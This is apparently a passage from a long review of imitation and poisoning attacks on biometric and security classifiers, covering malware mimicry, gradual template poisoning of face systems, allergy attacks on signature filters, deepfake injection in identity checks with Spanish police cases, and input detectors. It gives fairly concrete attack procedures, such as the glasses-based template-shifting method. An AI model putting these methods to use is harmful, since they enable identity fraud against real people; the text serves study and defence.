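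The attack had two versions. The weaker one stopped as soon as the detector changed its label to "benign", while the stronger one continued until the app's score was typical of real benign apps. Only the stronger version is mimicry in the full sense. Both versions succeeded, which suggests that a stricter threshold would not have protected either detector unless it also flagged many benign apps.

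Both detectors analyse an app's files without running it. The borrowed code does not run when the app does, so the attack is useful only against detectors of this kind. A detector that monitored the running app would still detect all of the malicious behaviour.

### What the attackers knew and what counted as success

The success rates from these domains are hard to compare, because the researchers gave their attackers different advantages and scored success differently.

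| Study | Data about the victim | Access to the system | Test that the imitation still works | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassis and Hengartner, voice | About 15 minutes of speech | Accept or reject only | Same transcript as the unaltered clone | Passing all three checks within a few attempts |
| Quiring and colleagues, source code | None, or two files | Scores for all authors | Same output on a test file | Victim named as author |
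| Meng and colleagues, compiled code | Programs in the training data | Full knowledge | None reported | Victim named as author |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, Android malware | No individual victim; a supply of benign apps | Full knowledge | App installs and starts | Label changes to "benign" |

Malware authors can collect data most easily because they can use any benign app, whereas imitating a particular person's voice requires recordings of that person. In the source code experiment, the attacker didn't need samples of the victim's code, but only because the system returned its scores, much as in the actigraphy attack.

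Imitations also succeeded more easily in the two authorship experiments because the methods had no minimum score and attributed every sample to a listed author. An investigator who required a minimum score, as a bank's voice check does, or who allowed for an author outside the list, would reject some of these imitations.

Keeping the imitated sample functional is harder for some of these attackers than for others. An attacker can say any sentence in another person's voice, or write almost any program in another programmer's style, so the imitation need not interfere with what the speech or code is for. With malware, the detector is meant to find the harmful function itself. The attacker can keep that function only if the detector classifies the file by other features, such as its fonts, its permissions or code that never runs.

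## Experiments in which imitations make a system reject genuine samples

The attacks described so far don't change the system, so they don't affect how it treats Anna herself. But many systems change in response to their inputs. Some phones add recent pictures to the owner's template so that they still recognise an owner who has grown a beard, and some network defences generate blocking rules from suspicious traffic. An imitation used in such an update is a form of poisoning, and it can make the system reject genuine samples.

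### How imitations shift a template

Suppose the door now measures the distance between a picture's embedding and Anna's template, accepts any picture within a distance of 1, and uses every accepted picture to update the template:

m_new = m_old + (x − m_old) / n

Here m is the template, x is the embedding of the accepted picture, and n is 10, so each accepted picture moves the template a tenth of the way towards itself. Anna's typical picture lies at 0 on a line and Mark's lies at 3, so the door rejects him. Mark submits an imitation at 1, just inside the limit, and the template moves to 0.1, so his next imitation can lie at 1.1.

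| Imitation | Its position | Template afterwards | Distance to Anna | Distance to Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 5th | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10th | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 11th | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 (rejected) | 1.9 |
| 20th | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 (rejected) | 1.0 (accepted) |

The door stops accepting Anna after the eleventh imitation and starts accepting Mark's own face after the twentieth. In between, it rejects both of them. If Mark's face were at 1.5, the door would accept him after five imitations and would still accept Anna. An attack can therefore let the attacker in, keep the victim out, or do both, depending on how far apart their faces are and when the attacker stops.

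The number of imitations Mark needs also depends on the update rule. If the template is the average of every picture the door has accepted, n grows by one with each picture, so each later imitation moves the template less. Mark then needs 19 imitations to lock Anna out and 68 to get in. In general, if the template must move a distance D and each imitation can lie at most d from it, Mark needs at least nD/d imitations when n is fixed, and at least n(e^(D/d) − 1) when n grows.

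Anna's own visits also protect her, because each one pulls the template back. With n fixed at 10, if she visits once after every imitation, the template approaches 1.0 but never passes it. If Mark makes two imitations for each of her visits, he can still lock her out.

### What happened to real templates

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) simulated this attack in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, using ten enrolment pictures of each of 40 people. The system used principal component analysis, an old method that describes a face by how it differs from an average face. The attacker knew the template and thresholds exactly, and the victim never logged in during the attack.

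With n fixed, most attacks completely replaced the victim's template with the attacker's after 10 to 20 imitations. After five imitations, the system accepted the attacker's own face 10% to 20% of the time, up from about 1%, and accepted the victim almost as often as before. After ten, it accepted the attacker nearly 50% of the time for most victims, and it accepted most victims significantly less often than before. The attack took far longer when n grew with each update.

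This is direct evidence that imitations can cause false rejections, but the system performed poorly even before the attack, when it rejected several people more than half the time.

A follow-up, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), extended the attack to systems with several templates per person, other matching methods and attackers with less knowledge. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) report in *Biometric Backdoors* that the false rejection rate in that work exceeded 40% after five imitations and 90% after ten. They attribute this rapid rise mainly to the system starting with only five enrolment pictures and discarding old samples as new ones arrived. The formula for a fixed n also predicts that halving n halves the number of imitations needed, and the 2012 experiment confirmed this.

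*LOPA* (2020) describes an attack on a fingerprint system that updates its own templates. The templates drifted, and the system's average acceptance rate for genuine fingers dropped by 42.86%.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested modern face networks and found that the attack caused almost no additional rejections of the victim. Their attacker wants lasting access without a disguise, and tries not to make the victim suspicious. A victim who notices frequent rejections might enrol again, which would erase the attacker's work.

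The attacker has one photo of the victim, knows the network and the update rule, and can only stand in front of the camera. He wears coloured glasses based on Sharif's frames. A program calculates a series of patterns that move his embedding in steps from his own face towards the victim's. He starts with a pattern close enough to the victim for the system to accept it. As the template shifts, he can use patterns closer to his own face, until the system accepts him without glasses. If the system rejects an attempt, he moves back towards the victim and tries again. To reduce rejections, he first rehearses on other people's pictures to learn how close he needs to be. The system accepted more than 79% of the samples he chose this way.

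The researchers simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of people by drawing the glasses onto photos. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The table gives the success rates for FaceNet, with ten enrolment pictures per victim.

| What the system compares a new picture with | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
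|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all stored samples | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| An average that favours recent samples | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| A boundary learned around the stored samples | 6% | 35% | 81% |
| The closest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |

The false rejection rate hardly changed on any of the three networks tested. These systems kept all ten enrolment samples, so the template always included the victim. In a system that uses the closest stored sample, new samples can't cause a false rejection while the threshold stays the same, because they can't increase the distance to the closest one. This design was also the easiest for the attacker to enter, so a low false rejection rate doesn't show that a template is intact.

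The success rates depend on the attacker knowing the network. When the researchers designed the glasses using a different network, the attack succeeded in only 5% to 30% of cases after ten attempts, mostly because the system never accepted the first sample. They didn't test printed glasses in front of a camera. That would be harder than Sharif's experiment, because the attacker has to control how far the embedding moves as well as its direction.

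The evidence for lockouts therefore comes from older face matching methods and one fingerprint system. In the best test on deep networks, the victim could still get in. Someone who only wants to keep Anna out may also have an easier method. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Apple's Face ID asks for a PIN after five failed attempts. At a door with a similar limit, Mark could make the face check unavailable to Anna just by failing it repeatedly.

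### What it costs to protect a template

Freezing the template after enrolment stops these attacks completely, but recognition then gets worse as people change. *Adaptive Biometric Systems*, a review of template updating, gives this as the reason for adapting templates. Orru notes in a doctoral thesis that face recognition based on deep learning still suffers from ageing and from changes in expression, pose and lighting. An operator could keep the template current by asking users to enrol again every few years, though this would be somewhat inconvenient.

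Another option is to update the template only after a second proof of identity. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, Windows Hello asks for a PIN or password before it updates a template. Face ID updates after a successful match, or after a failed match if the user promptly enters the passcode. An attacker without the PIN or password can't poison a Windows Hello template, but users have to enter one of them whenever their template needs to change.

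Setting a stricter threshold for updates than for access slows the attack, but it also makes the template worse at following changes in the genuine user. In the example, halving the update distance from 1 to 0.5 raises the number of imitations needed to lock Anna out from 11 to 21 with n fixed, or from 19 to 68 with a growing n. But the strict threshold also excludes the genuine pictures that differ most from the template, which are the ones the system needs to keep up with her. Biggio and colleagues set their update threshold so strictly that no ordinary impostor in their tuning data passed it. As a result, most people's templates never changed during normal use. The attacker, who knew the threshold, could still shift them by placing each imitation just inside it, which a frozen template would have prevented.

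Other defences monitor how the template changes. Lovisotto and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to undo a series of updates if it quickly moves the template outside a fixed sphere. They object that genuine changes in a user's appearance can have the same effect. When one man in their data grew a moustache, his pictures with it clustered apart from his others, so a tight sphere would have kept them out of his template. A second proposal tests each update on a reserve set of genuine samples and discards the update if too many of them are rejected. This should detect a lockout early, but it would probably miss the attack with the glasses, which barely changed the false rejection rate. Biometric systems also don't normally have such a reserve set.

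Lovisotto and colleagues propose checking the direction of successive updates instead. The imitations all move the template towards the attacker, whereas genuine pictures tend to scatter around it. The detector calculates the direction from each new sample to the template, and the cosine of the angle between this direction and the previous one. A cosine above a threshold means that both samples move the template in much the same direction, so the detector raises an alarm. The researchers chose the threshold at which the detector flags genuine updates as often as it misses malicious ones, and tested the detector on more than 1.1 million genuine updates. The table shows this equal error rate for different kinds of genuine change.

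| Genuine change | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

The detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second imitation, when the system still accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6% of the time. However, it would also wrongly flag about one in 13 genuine updates on FaceNet, or roughly 20 a year if Anna's template updated once every working day. Discarding a few ordinary pictures does little harm, but someone who has just started wearing glasses needs those updates most. The error rate nearly doubles for people wearing glasses or sunglasses, because these shift the embedding in a consistent direction.

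In real use, the detector could raise more false alarms and miss more attacks than it did in the experiments. The researchers put the genuine pictures within each group in random order, but two consecutive pictures from Anna's phone often share the same room, light and haircut, so they may pull in more similar directions. The malicious sequences contained only imitations. If Anna logs in between two of Mark's attempts, the detector compares each of his samples with one of hers and may miss the attack. Comparing samples further apart might fix this, but would create more opportunities for false alarms.

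### Filters that block legitimate requests

In network security, an imitation can cause a certain kind of request to be blocked for everyone who sends it. In the early 2000s, researchers built systems to stop worms, malicious programs that spread between computers without human help. These systems collected suspicious traffic, extracted patterns called signatures, and passed them to a filter that blocked all matching traffic.

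Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, used automatic signature generation to block legitimate requests to the network it was meant to protect. In an allergy attack, unlike a mimicry attack, the attacker wants the system to flag the traffic. The attacker makes harmless requests look suspicious, so the system generates a signature for them and the filter blocks the same requests from genuine visitors.

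Chung and Mok tested the attack on Autograph, which treats a computer as suspicious if many of its connection attempts fail, because worms searching for new victims often cause such failures. Autograph cuts the data from suspicious computers into blocks and turns the most common blocks into signatures. The attacker's computers first behaved like a worm searching for victims, then sent pieces of ordinary web page requests.

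The researchers used two attacking computers to target three pages on their department's website. In every configuration where the pieces were long enough for Autograph to use, at least eight of ten rounds produced one or more signatures. The researchers had put the blocks from the complete requests on a list of blocks that Autograph was not allowed to use, but the pieces produced new blocks that were not on the list.

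Many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer, then a leading browser, with little effect on other browsers. A real filter would have kept blocking these requests until someone removed the signatures. But Chung and Mok ran Autograph on recordings of the attack without any other traffic, so they didn't measure how many visitors a working filter would have blocked. They expected an attacker could overcome the background traffic by using more computers and repeating the attack more times.

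Testing each new signature on a collection of normal traffic, and rejecting it if it matches, doesn't stop an attacker from targeting requests that don't exist yet. Many news sites put the date in their web addresses, so a signature containing next week's date would pass this test today and then block articles next week. Chung and Mok later argued that such tests fail more generally, and described two advanced attacks that the tests can't stop.

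They also analysed eight other systems without attacking them, and identified the main weakness as generating signatures without establishing which part of the input does the damage. An attack is also easier if the detector often mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, or if the system uses one property to decide what is suspicious and another to decide what to block. Autograph, for example, identifies suspicious computers by their failed connections but filters traffic by its content.

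Chung and Mok concluded that one of the eight, Vigilante, did not appear vulnerable. It detects when an input takes control of a program, replays the attack, and works out which conditions the input had to meet for the attack to work. Its filter then blocks only inputs that meet those conditions, so it does not block harmless web requests.

Even a system that detects attacks perfectly can be misled if it learns from everything in the malicious input. *Paragraph* (2006), by Newsome, Karp and Song, studies an attacker who sends only real worms, all correctly labelled, but adds irrelevant features to them to mislead the learning program. Most of the paper's attacks help worms escape detection, but the correlated outlier attack can also make the system block legitimate requests.

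They analysed it on a version of Polygraph, another signature system, that gives each feature a weight. The weight is the feature's frequency in worms divided by its frequency in normal traffic, and the system multiplies the weights of all the features it finds in a request. Suppose ten features always appear together in 5% of normal requests, and each worm contains three of them at random. Each feature then appears in 30% of worms and 5% of normal requests, so its weight is 6. If the worm's own necessary features have a combined weight of 10,000, the scores are

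worm: 10,000 × 6³ = 2,160,000

legitimate request with all ten features: 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176

Polygraph rates the legitimate request 28 times as suspicious as the worm. It multiplies the ten weights as if the features were independent, but in normal traffic they always appear together and so amount to a single piece of evidence. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks 5% of legitimate requests. If the operator tolerates only 1% false alarms, Polygraph raises the threshold and misses every worm. Collecting more worms doesn't help, because the new ones have the same mixture of features.

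Newsome and colleagues calculated that the attack works for a wide range of feature frequencies. The attacker has to guess which features are common enough in normal traffic to cause trouble but rare enough to look suspicious. The researchers suggest that spammers could do something similar by adding phrases from job offers to their messages, though they did not test this on a spam filter. A user who marked these messages as spam might then train the filter to hide a real offer.

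Like Chung and Mok, they recommend basing signatures on the parts of an input that cause the damage. This requires closely observing the vulnerable software as it runs, which makes such systems harder to deploy than ones that only monitor traffic. The approach also has no direct equivalent for Anna's template, because a picture that shifts the template need not contain any harmful part that the system could isolate.

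## Attacks observed on deployed identity checks

Banks, betting sites and telephone companies often need to confirm who a new customer is without meeting them. In remote identity proofing, the applicant submits an identity document and a live video of their face, and the company decides whether the document is real and belongs to the person in the video. A criminal who passes this check once can get a bank account or a legally valid signature in someone else's name.

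### Both sides of the comparison come from the applicant

Suppose Anna opens a bank account on her phone. The app asks her to photograph her identity card and then to look into the camera, perhaps while turning her head. Software reads the card and looks for signs of forgery, and liveness detection checks that a live person is in front of the camera. A matching step then compares a frame x from the video with the photo r on the card, and Anna passes if

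s(x, r) ≥ τ

Some companies have an employee carry out part of the process on a video call.

At the office door, the software computed Anna's template from a picture taken by the company's own camera. In remote proofing, the applicant supplies both x and r, so Mark has two ways to make them match. He can alter his face in the video to match the photo on Anna's card, or he can forge a card with Anna's name and his own photo. If he forges the card, his unaltered face correctly passes the matching step because the photo is of him. Only the document check, or a comparison with a photo from a government record, could stop him.

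The industry's use of the term "impersonation attack" can be confusing. ABI Research's *Observed Biometric Attack Patterns Tend Towards Digital Injection* uses it for someone who shows their own face and claims to be another person, and describes this as largely harmless if the matching software is good. The criminals in police reports prepare far more carefully.

### Three places to inject a false video

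Holding a mask up to a phone's camera is a presentation attack, whereas in an injection attack the false picture enters the system somewhere behind the lens. At a 2026 conference, Chris Allgrove, co-founder of the testing company Ingenium Biometrics, described three places where it can enter, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026).

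Attackers can tamper with the input to an identity check in three places. They can substitute fabricated video for the output of a real camera, replace the picture inside the app or device after the camera has captured it, or change the data on its way from the app to the remote service that makes the decision. The matching software may receive exactly the same picture in all three cases, but the attacks leave traces in different places. For example, a check on whether the camera is real won't detect data that someone replaced after a real camera recorded it.

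Allgrove said that suppliers disagree about which parts of this path they have to protect, and that some consider the data beyond their scope once their app has processed it. A bank that buys its app from one supplier and its matching service from another could therefore have a section of the path that neither protects. The attack methods also vary in quality. According to Allgrove, software that simulates a whole phone mostly fails against systems that look for injection.

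His co-presenter, the biometrics researcher Stephanie Schuckers, considers detecting either kind of attack to be liveness detection, but said companies often need to address the two separately. A check for mask edges or screen glare will not flag injected footage of a real person.

### The arrest in Murcia

In August 2026, Spain's National Police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia who had allegedly attacked a company that issues digital certificates. As SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) explains, people in Spain and other EU countries use such certificates to prove their identity online and sign documents with legal effect. Police believe the man wanted the certificates so he could commit fraud later.

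Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* gives the most detailed version of the police account. According to police, the man held up a forged national identity card in the company's verification calls while software changed his face in real time to match the card's photo. He allegedly made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 real people. He tilted the forged cards in front of his webcam under household spotlights with coloured bulbs to imitate the holograms of real cards.

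The alleged method combined both kinds of attack, showing a physical fake card to a real camera and using software to alter the face before it reached the company. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026), citing The Register, calls the face swap camera injection and argues that a system for detecting injection could have stopped it.

During one call, the software lagged and the false face disappeared for about a second. The company's security staff saw the man's real face, and police say this allowed them to identify him. The investigation began after the company reported a series of suspicious requests, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026), though many headlines give the impression that the glitch alone gave him away. Investigators also traced his emails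 and payments. They found more than 320 phone lines linked to 24 devices, and most of the lines were registered to stolen identities and bought in shops in Murcia.

The published accounts describe an arrest, not a conviction, and the suspected offence is the repeated forgery of official documents. Help Net Security points out that police have not said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded. Europa Press writes that the suspect managed to impersonate multiple victims, which could mean either that he obtained certificates or only that he appeared on screen with their faces. It is also unclear whether any software compared his face with the card. If employees made that comparison by eye, the face swap may never have fooled a classifier.

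### Two cases without an artificial face

Two other Spanish investigations suggest that criminals can get past identity checks without generating a face at all.

The Guardia Civil, a Spanish police force, identified 37 people whose identities a group had allegedly used to open accounts for sports betting and money laundering. La Voz de Galicia's *Desarticulan una trama con 37 víctimas que suplantaba identidades para hacer apuestas* (2026) reports that the group advertised fake jobs and asked applicants for copies of their identity documents and videos of themselves. The group then broke off contact and allegedly used the material to pass the identity checks that financial companies must carry out on new customers.

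Police have not explained how the group submitted the videos. If the group passed them off as live, the failure would lie with liveness detection, or with a company that required too little proof of liveness, rather than with the matching step.

None of the checks exposed the scheme. The investigation began when a man complained that the tax agency had sent him a demand over gambling winnings in 2024 that he never had. The alleged leader also ran a telecommunications company, and police say he used his position to register at least 17 prepaid phone lines under stolen identities. An insider like this can register the customer himself, so he doesn't need to deceive an identity check.

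In the second investigation, police arrested 30 people suspected of buying expensive cars on credit in other people's names. El Periódico Extremadura's *Un detenido en Plasencia como parte de una organización criminal* (2026) reports that the leaders offered vulnerable people, many of them homeless or addicted to drugs, €1,000 each for the use of their photos. The group allegedly printed the photos on forged identity cards with the victims' personal data. The recruits, dressed in smart clothes and sometimes wigs, glasses or false moustaches, then collected the cars from dealerships.

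This is Mark's second option, changing the card to match the face. The recruits didn't need to look like the victims, and a face recognition system at the dealership would probably have confirmed that each recruit matched the card. The people deceived were lenders and car dealers. A lender noticed irregularities in one purchase and reported them in early 2025.

| Case | What the criminals allegedly showed | Check that failed, if the account is right | How it came to light |
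|---|---|---|---|
| Murcia, certificates | Forged card and a live face swap | Not established, since police have not said how many attempts succeeded | The company reported suspicious requests, and the face swap lagged |
| Valladolid, betting accounts | Victims' own documents and videos | Probably the check that the applicant was present | A victim received a tax demand |
| Cars bought on credit | Forged cards with recruits' real faces | Document checks by lenders and dealers | A lender noticed irregularities |

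All three accounts come from police in one country, and none has yet been tested in court. They are good evidence that investigators now encounter such methods, but they can't show which method is most common.

### What the growth figures measure

Companies that sell identity checks publish much larger numbers. *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026), by the British supplier iProov, reports a 741% annual increase in injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* calls this the overall increase, while The Paypers' *iProov's 2026 Threat Intelligence Report flags surge in AI-driven identity attacks* applies it only to iOS, Apple's iPhone operating system.

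The iOS reading is almost certainly right. iProov says that attacks on iOS devices rose by 14% in the first half of 2025 and by 1,151% in the second half, compared with a year earlier. If a and b are the numbers of attacks in the two halves of 2024, an annual increase of 741% means that

1.14a + 12.51b = 8.41(a + b)

This holds if b is about 1.8 times a, which is plausible. The 741% is then the average of the two half-year increases, weighted by the number of attacks in each half of 2024.

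A percentage increase doesn't show how common the attacks are. According to Biometric Update's *iProov tops 1M daily identity verifications as deepfake threats escalate*, iProov handles more than a million verifications a day, or at least 365 million a year. Attacks would have increased by 741% whether they rose from 100 to 841 a year or from 100,000 to 841,000, but they would end up as about one in 434,000 verifications in the first case and one in 434 in the second. Only the second would worry most banks. The first may be closer to the truth for iPhones, which Biometric Update describes as having been relatively immune to injection for years, because small starting numbers easily produce huge percentage increases.

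iProov's figures also depend on its ability to recognise an attack. The number could rise because criminals attack more often, because iProov's detectors improve, because it gains customers in places with more fraud, or because one group repeats its attempts many times. iProov has a commercial interest in the first explanation, since it sells protection against injection. That doesn't make the figure false, and the company is well placed to notice a new method early. But outsiders would need the number of attacks, the number of verifications and a consistent method of detection to judge the trend.

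Figures from the African supplier Smile ID have a similar weakness. Biometric Update's *87% of failed biometric verifications in Southern Africa due to AI spoofing* reports the company's finding that 87% of rejected attempts in the region involved AI-assisted impersonation. If 100 of 10,000 applications were rejected, for example, that would be 87 applications, or 0.87% of the total. The percentage doesn't show how many fakes were among the 9,900 applications that passed.

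Smile ID's announcement, *From ‘Selfies to Signals’* (2026), adds that signals from its software on customers' phones triggered nearly 90% of the fraud it blocked in 2025, up from 68% the year before. That increase reflects how Smile ID looks for fraud at least as much as what criminals do. The announcement also reports that attempts with reused identity data more than doubled in a year, so the number of attempts may grow much faster than the number of criminals. For example, the Murcia case would count as 38 attempts, all by one man.

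### What the police figures add

The *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) from INTERPOL, the international police organisation, combines survey answers from 36 of the 49 African member countries surveyed with case reports and data from security companies.

The most widely quoted result, from INTERPOL's (2026) announcement of the report, is that AI enables 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa. This figure covers crimes from AI-written phishing emails to blackmail with fake nude images, so it is not an estimate of attacks on identity checks. Identity theft and financial fraud together made up 14% of reported cases in the survey, and only an unknown fraction of those would involve a false face.

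The report says that criminals increasingly use AI-generated identities to get past customer checks, but it cites Sumsub, another company that sells identity verification, so the claim doesn't independently confirm what the suppliers report. Many of these identities are synthetic, combining real personal data with invented details. JURIST's *INTERPOL report finds AI linked to over half of cybercrime in Africa* (2026) describes cases in Tanzania and Kenya in which criminals added deepfaked faces to stolen data. If the face belongs to nobody, the attacker doesn't have to resemble a particular victim. This fraud is serious, but easier than passing as Anna to a system that already has her photo.

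Reported losses from cybercrime rose from $192 million to $484 million in a year, but INTERPOL estimates direct damage of at least $5 billion, about ten times the reported amount. In the ransomware section of its report, 89% of respondents describe underreporting as a widespread problem. Identity fraud may be even harder to count, because police often can't recognise it. Help Net Security's *INTERPOL flags AI as the new engine of African cybercrime* (2026) notes that many agencies lack the staff and forensic tools to investigate deepfakes and synthetic identities.

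### Which attacks never reach the statistics

A successful impersonation looks like an ordinary new customer, so the company learns of it only if something goes wrong later, and the victim may not find out for years. In the betting case, a tax demand on winnings from 2024 exposed the accounts. If the accounts had lost money, the tax agency would have had no reason to send one. The cases police see therefore tend to involve careless criminals or faulty software, while a face swap without a lag could go unrecorded.

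A company that rejects a suspicious video has usually lost nothing, so it has little reason to call the police. The supplier of its identity check may still count the attempt. As a result, supplier statistics consist largely of failed attacks, while police reports mostly cover attacks that caused harm or aroused suspicion. Neither source alone can give the success rate, which requires counts of both successful and failed attacks.

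Public databases can further blur the difference between attempted and completed fraud. OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, with an AI-generated summary. It classifies the case as one in which harm occurred, although police have not said how many certificates the man obtained, if any. A tally of the monitor's entries would count news stories, and might not separate attempts from completed frauds.

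Surveys of victims can also miss deepfakes used in remote identity checks, because the person being impersonated isn't there to notice them. Biometric Update mentions a survey in which 12% of US fraud victims in 2025 noticed the use of a deepfake or other AI. Victims mostly notice deepfakes that criminals show to them directly, which don't have to fool a classifier. For example, JURIST says criminals used a cloned voice and video of the governor of South Africa's central bank to get people to transfer money to fake investment platforms.

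Reports rarely distinguish between attacks that fooled a person and attacks that fooled a model, even though the two need different remedies. Training or a second reviewer might help if an employee judged the Murcia face swap by eye and accepted it, but better training in judging faces would make little difference if the employee relied on a high score from matching software. Outsiders could tell which happened if the company published the result of each stage of the check, but companies have little incentive to do so because criminals would also learn which stages failed.

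### How criminal practice differs from laboratory attacks

The man in Murcia allegedly worked under conditions unlike those in most experiments on faces. Nothing in the police account suggests that he knew the internals of a face recognition network or saw any scores. The 38 attempts targeted more than 30 identities, so at most seven could have reused an identity. Even the score-based attack on Amazon's service that used the fewest queries needed 100 per victim, and attacks that used only decisions needed thousands.

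He did control the video, as many laboratory attackers do, but he had to satisfy people who could ask him to move or tilt the card. His fake therefore had to work continuously, whereas an attack on a single image needs to succeed only once. A one-second lag would not matter in most experiments on still pictures. Of the experiments covered so far, Kassis and Hengartner's work on cloned voices comes closest to these conditions.

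Any accurate network should match a realistic fake picture of Anna with Anna, so the attacker doesn't need to know which network the company uses, and a more accurate network wouldn't protect the company. The same picture can also convince a human reviewer. Optimised perturbations, by contrast, often fail to transfer to unknown networks, and a faintly altered portrait of Mark would not persuade an employee who compares it with Anna's card.

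A fake that looks realistic to people doesn't necessarily match the target's face in a face-matching system. In tests of face-swapping apps by Schuckers' laboratory, one app's output matched the target in every frame, while another's looked convincing at a glance but matched in none, according to Biometric Update. Schuckers also said that most of the standard datasets for training detection systems contain fakes that don't match the person they're meant to imitate. Statistics that count every deepfake as a threat to face matching may therefore include many that would have failed to match.

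None of the three police accounts mentions an optimised perturbation. Europa Press comes closest, reporting that the forged cards in Murcia carried digitally altered photos, but it doesn't describe the alterations, and ordinary photo editing would explain them. This is weak evidence that no perturbation was used, since investigators who weren't looking for one wouldn't notice it if it was too faint to see. To find one, they would need the original image files and could compare the scores from several networks. If one network gave a picture a high match score for the victim, while the other networks and a human observer identified someone else, that would be a good reason to suspect deliberate optimisation.

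Criminals may find such methods more useful if companies get better at detecting face swaps. They could then keep the realistic face and add a small perturbation aimed only at the detector, much as Kassis and Hengartner disguised finished voice clones. Altered document photos are another likely use. In the Spanish cases, however, the alleged criminals had simpler options, including asking victims for a video.

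## Tests of detectors that inspect inputs and queries

A company can try to stop imitations by putting a detector in front of the classifier. This program examines each sample and either passes it on or raises an alarm. Some detectors examine each picture or recording on its own, while others compare it with earlier queries.

### A limit that applies to every detector

A detector's detection rate is the share of imitations it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of genuine samples it flags. Let P be the probability distribution of genuine samples and Q that of imitations. A detector divides all possible samples into a set A that raises an alarm and a remainder that doesn't. Its detection rate is then Q(A), and its false alarm rate is P(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap that any set can produce:

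TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)|, over all sets A

From this definition it follows at once that

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

The distance is 1 if genuine samples and imitations never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. In a made-up example, a detector measures only how grainy a picture is.

| Grain | Genuine pictures | Crude imitations | Better imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
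| Low | 70% | 10% | 55% |
| Medium | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| High | 5% | 70% | 15% |

For the crude imitations, the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate is widest when the detector flags only high grain. It then catches 70% of them with 5% false alarms, so the distance is 0.65. For the better imitations, the gap is widest when the detector flags both medium and high grain. It then catches 45% with 30% false alarms, so the distance is only 0.15. Any detector that caught 95% of the better imitations would therefore have to flag at least 80% of genuine pictures.

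The limit depends on what information the detector receives. A detector that also has data about the camera, or a record of earlier queries, works with different distributions, which may lie further apart. Nobody knows P and Q for real pictures, so an operator can't calculate the limit in advance. The attacker's picture also has to look like Mark and score as Anna, which may leave traces that genuine pictures lack.

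### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 samples, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine samples. This produces 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Accuracy does not reveal this problem. The bank's detector classifies 99.0% of the samples correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore ask researchers to report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

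Whether 999 false alarms matter depends on what happens after each alarm. If the app just asks for another picture, few customers will mind. If an employee spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing all 1,094 takes about 91 hours.

### Comparing a picture with a simplified copy

A small calculated change to a picture often stops working if someone blurs the picture or reduces its number of colours. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, turned this into a detector. The classifier labels the original picture x and one or more simplified copies x′, and the detector adds up the differences between the two lists of probabilities:

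score = Σ |p_j(x) − p_j(x′)|, summed over all classes j

If the detector checks several copies, it uses the highest score. Suppose a classifier gives Mark's altered portrait a probability of 0.90 for Anna and 0.05 for Mark, but gives a smoothed copy 0.10 for Anna and 0.85 for Mark. Each probability changes by 0.80, so these two names alone add 1.6 to the score, which can't exceed 2. For a genuine picture of Anna, her probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.90, giving a score of about 0.1.

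The researchers set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the legitimate pictures used for tuning exceeded it. They tested the detector on 11 attacks that were not designed to evade it. It caught 98% of the successful attacks on handwritten digits and about 85% on two sets of photos, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the bank example, a false alarm rate of 5% would mean 4,995 false alarms.

The detection rate averaged 85% but varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of pictures made with one simple attack that aims for any wrong label. It caught 84% to 100% of those made with attacks that aim for a chosen label, as an impersonator must. The higher rates are encouraging, but each percentage comes from a small number of pictures.

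The method also detects only imitations that rely on small changes to the input. A good face swap of Anna still looks like Anna after smoothing, so the score stays low. Even for small changes, the original results didn't hold up. *Feature Squeezing* largely left testing against attackers who adapt to the detector for future work, and *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of existing attacks readily got past it with little visible distortion.

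### Looking for unusual internal representations

Other detectors examine the numbers inside the network. If the network labels a picture "Anna", its internal representation should resemble those of the training pictures of Anna. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) measures this with a density score:

density(x) = average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²), over all training pictures s with the same label

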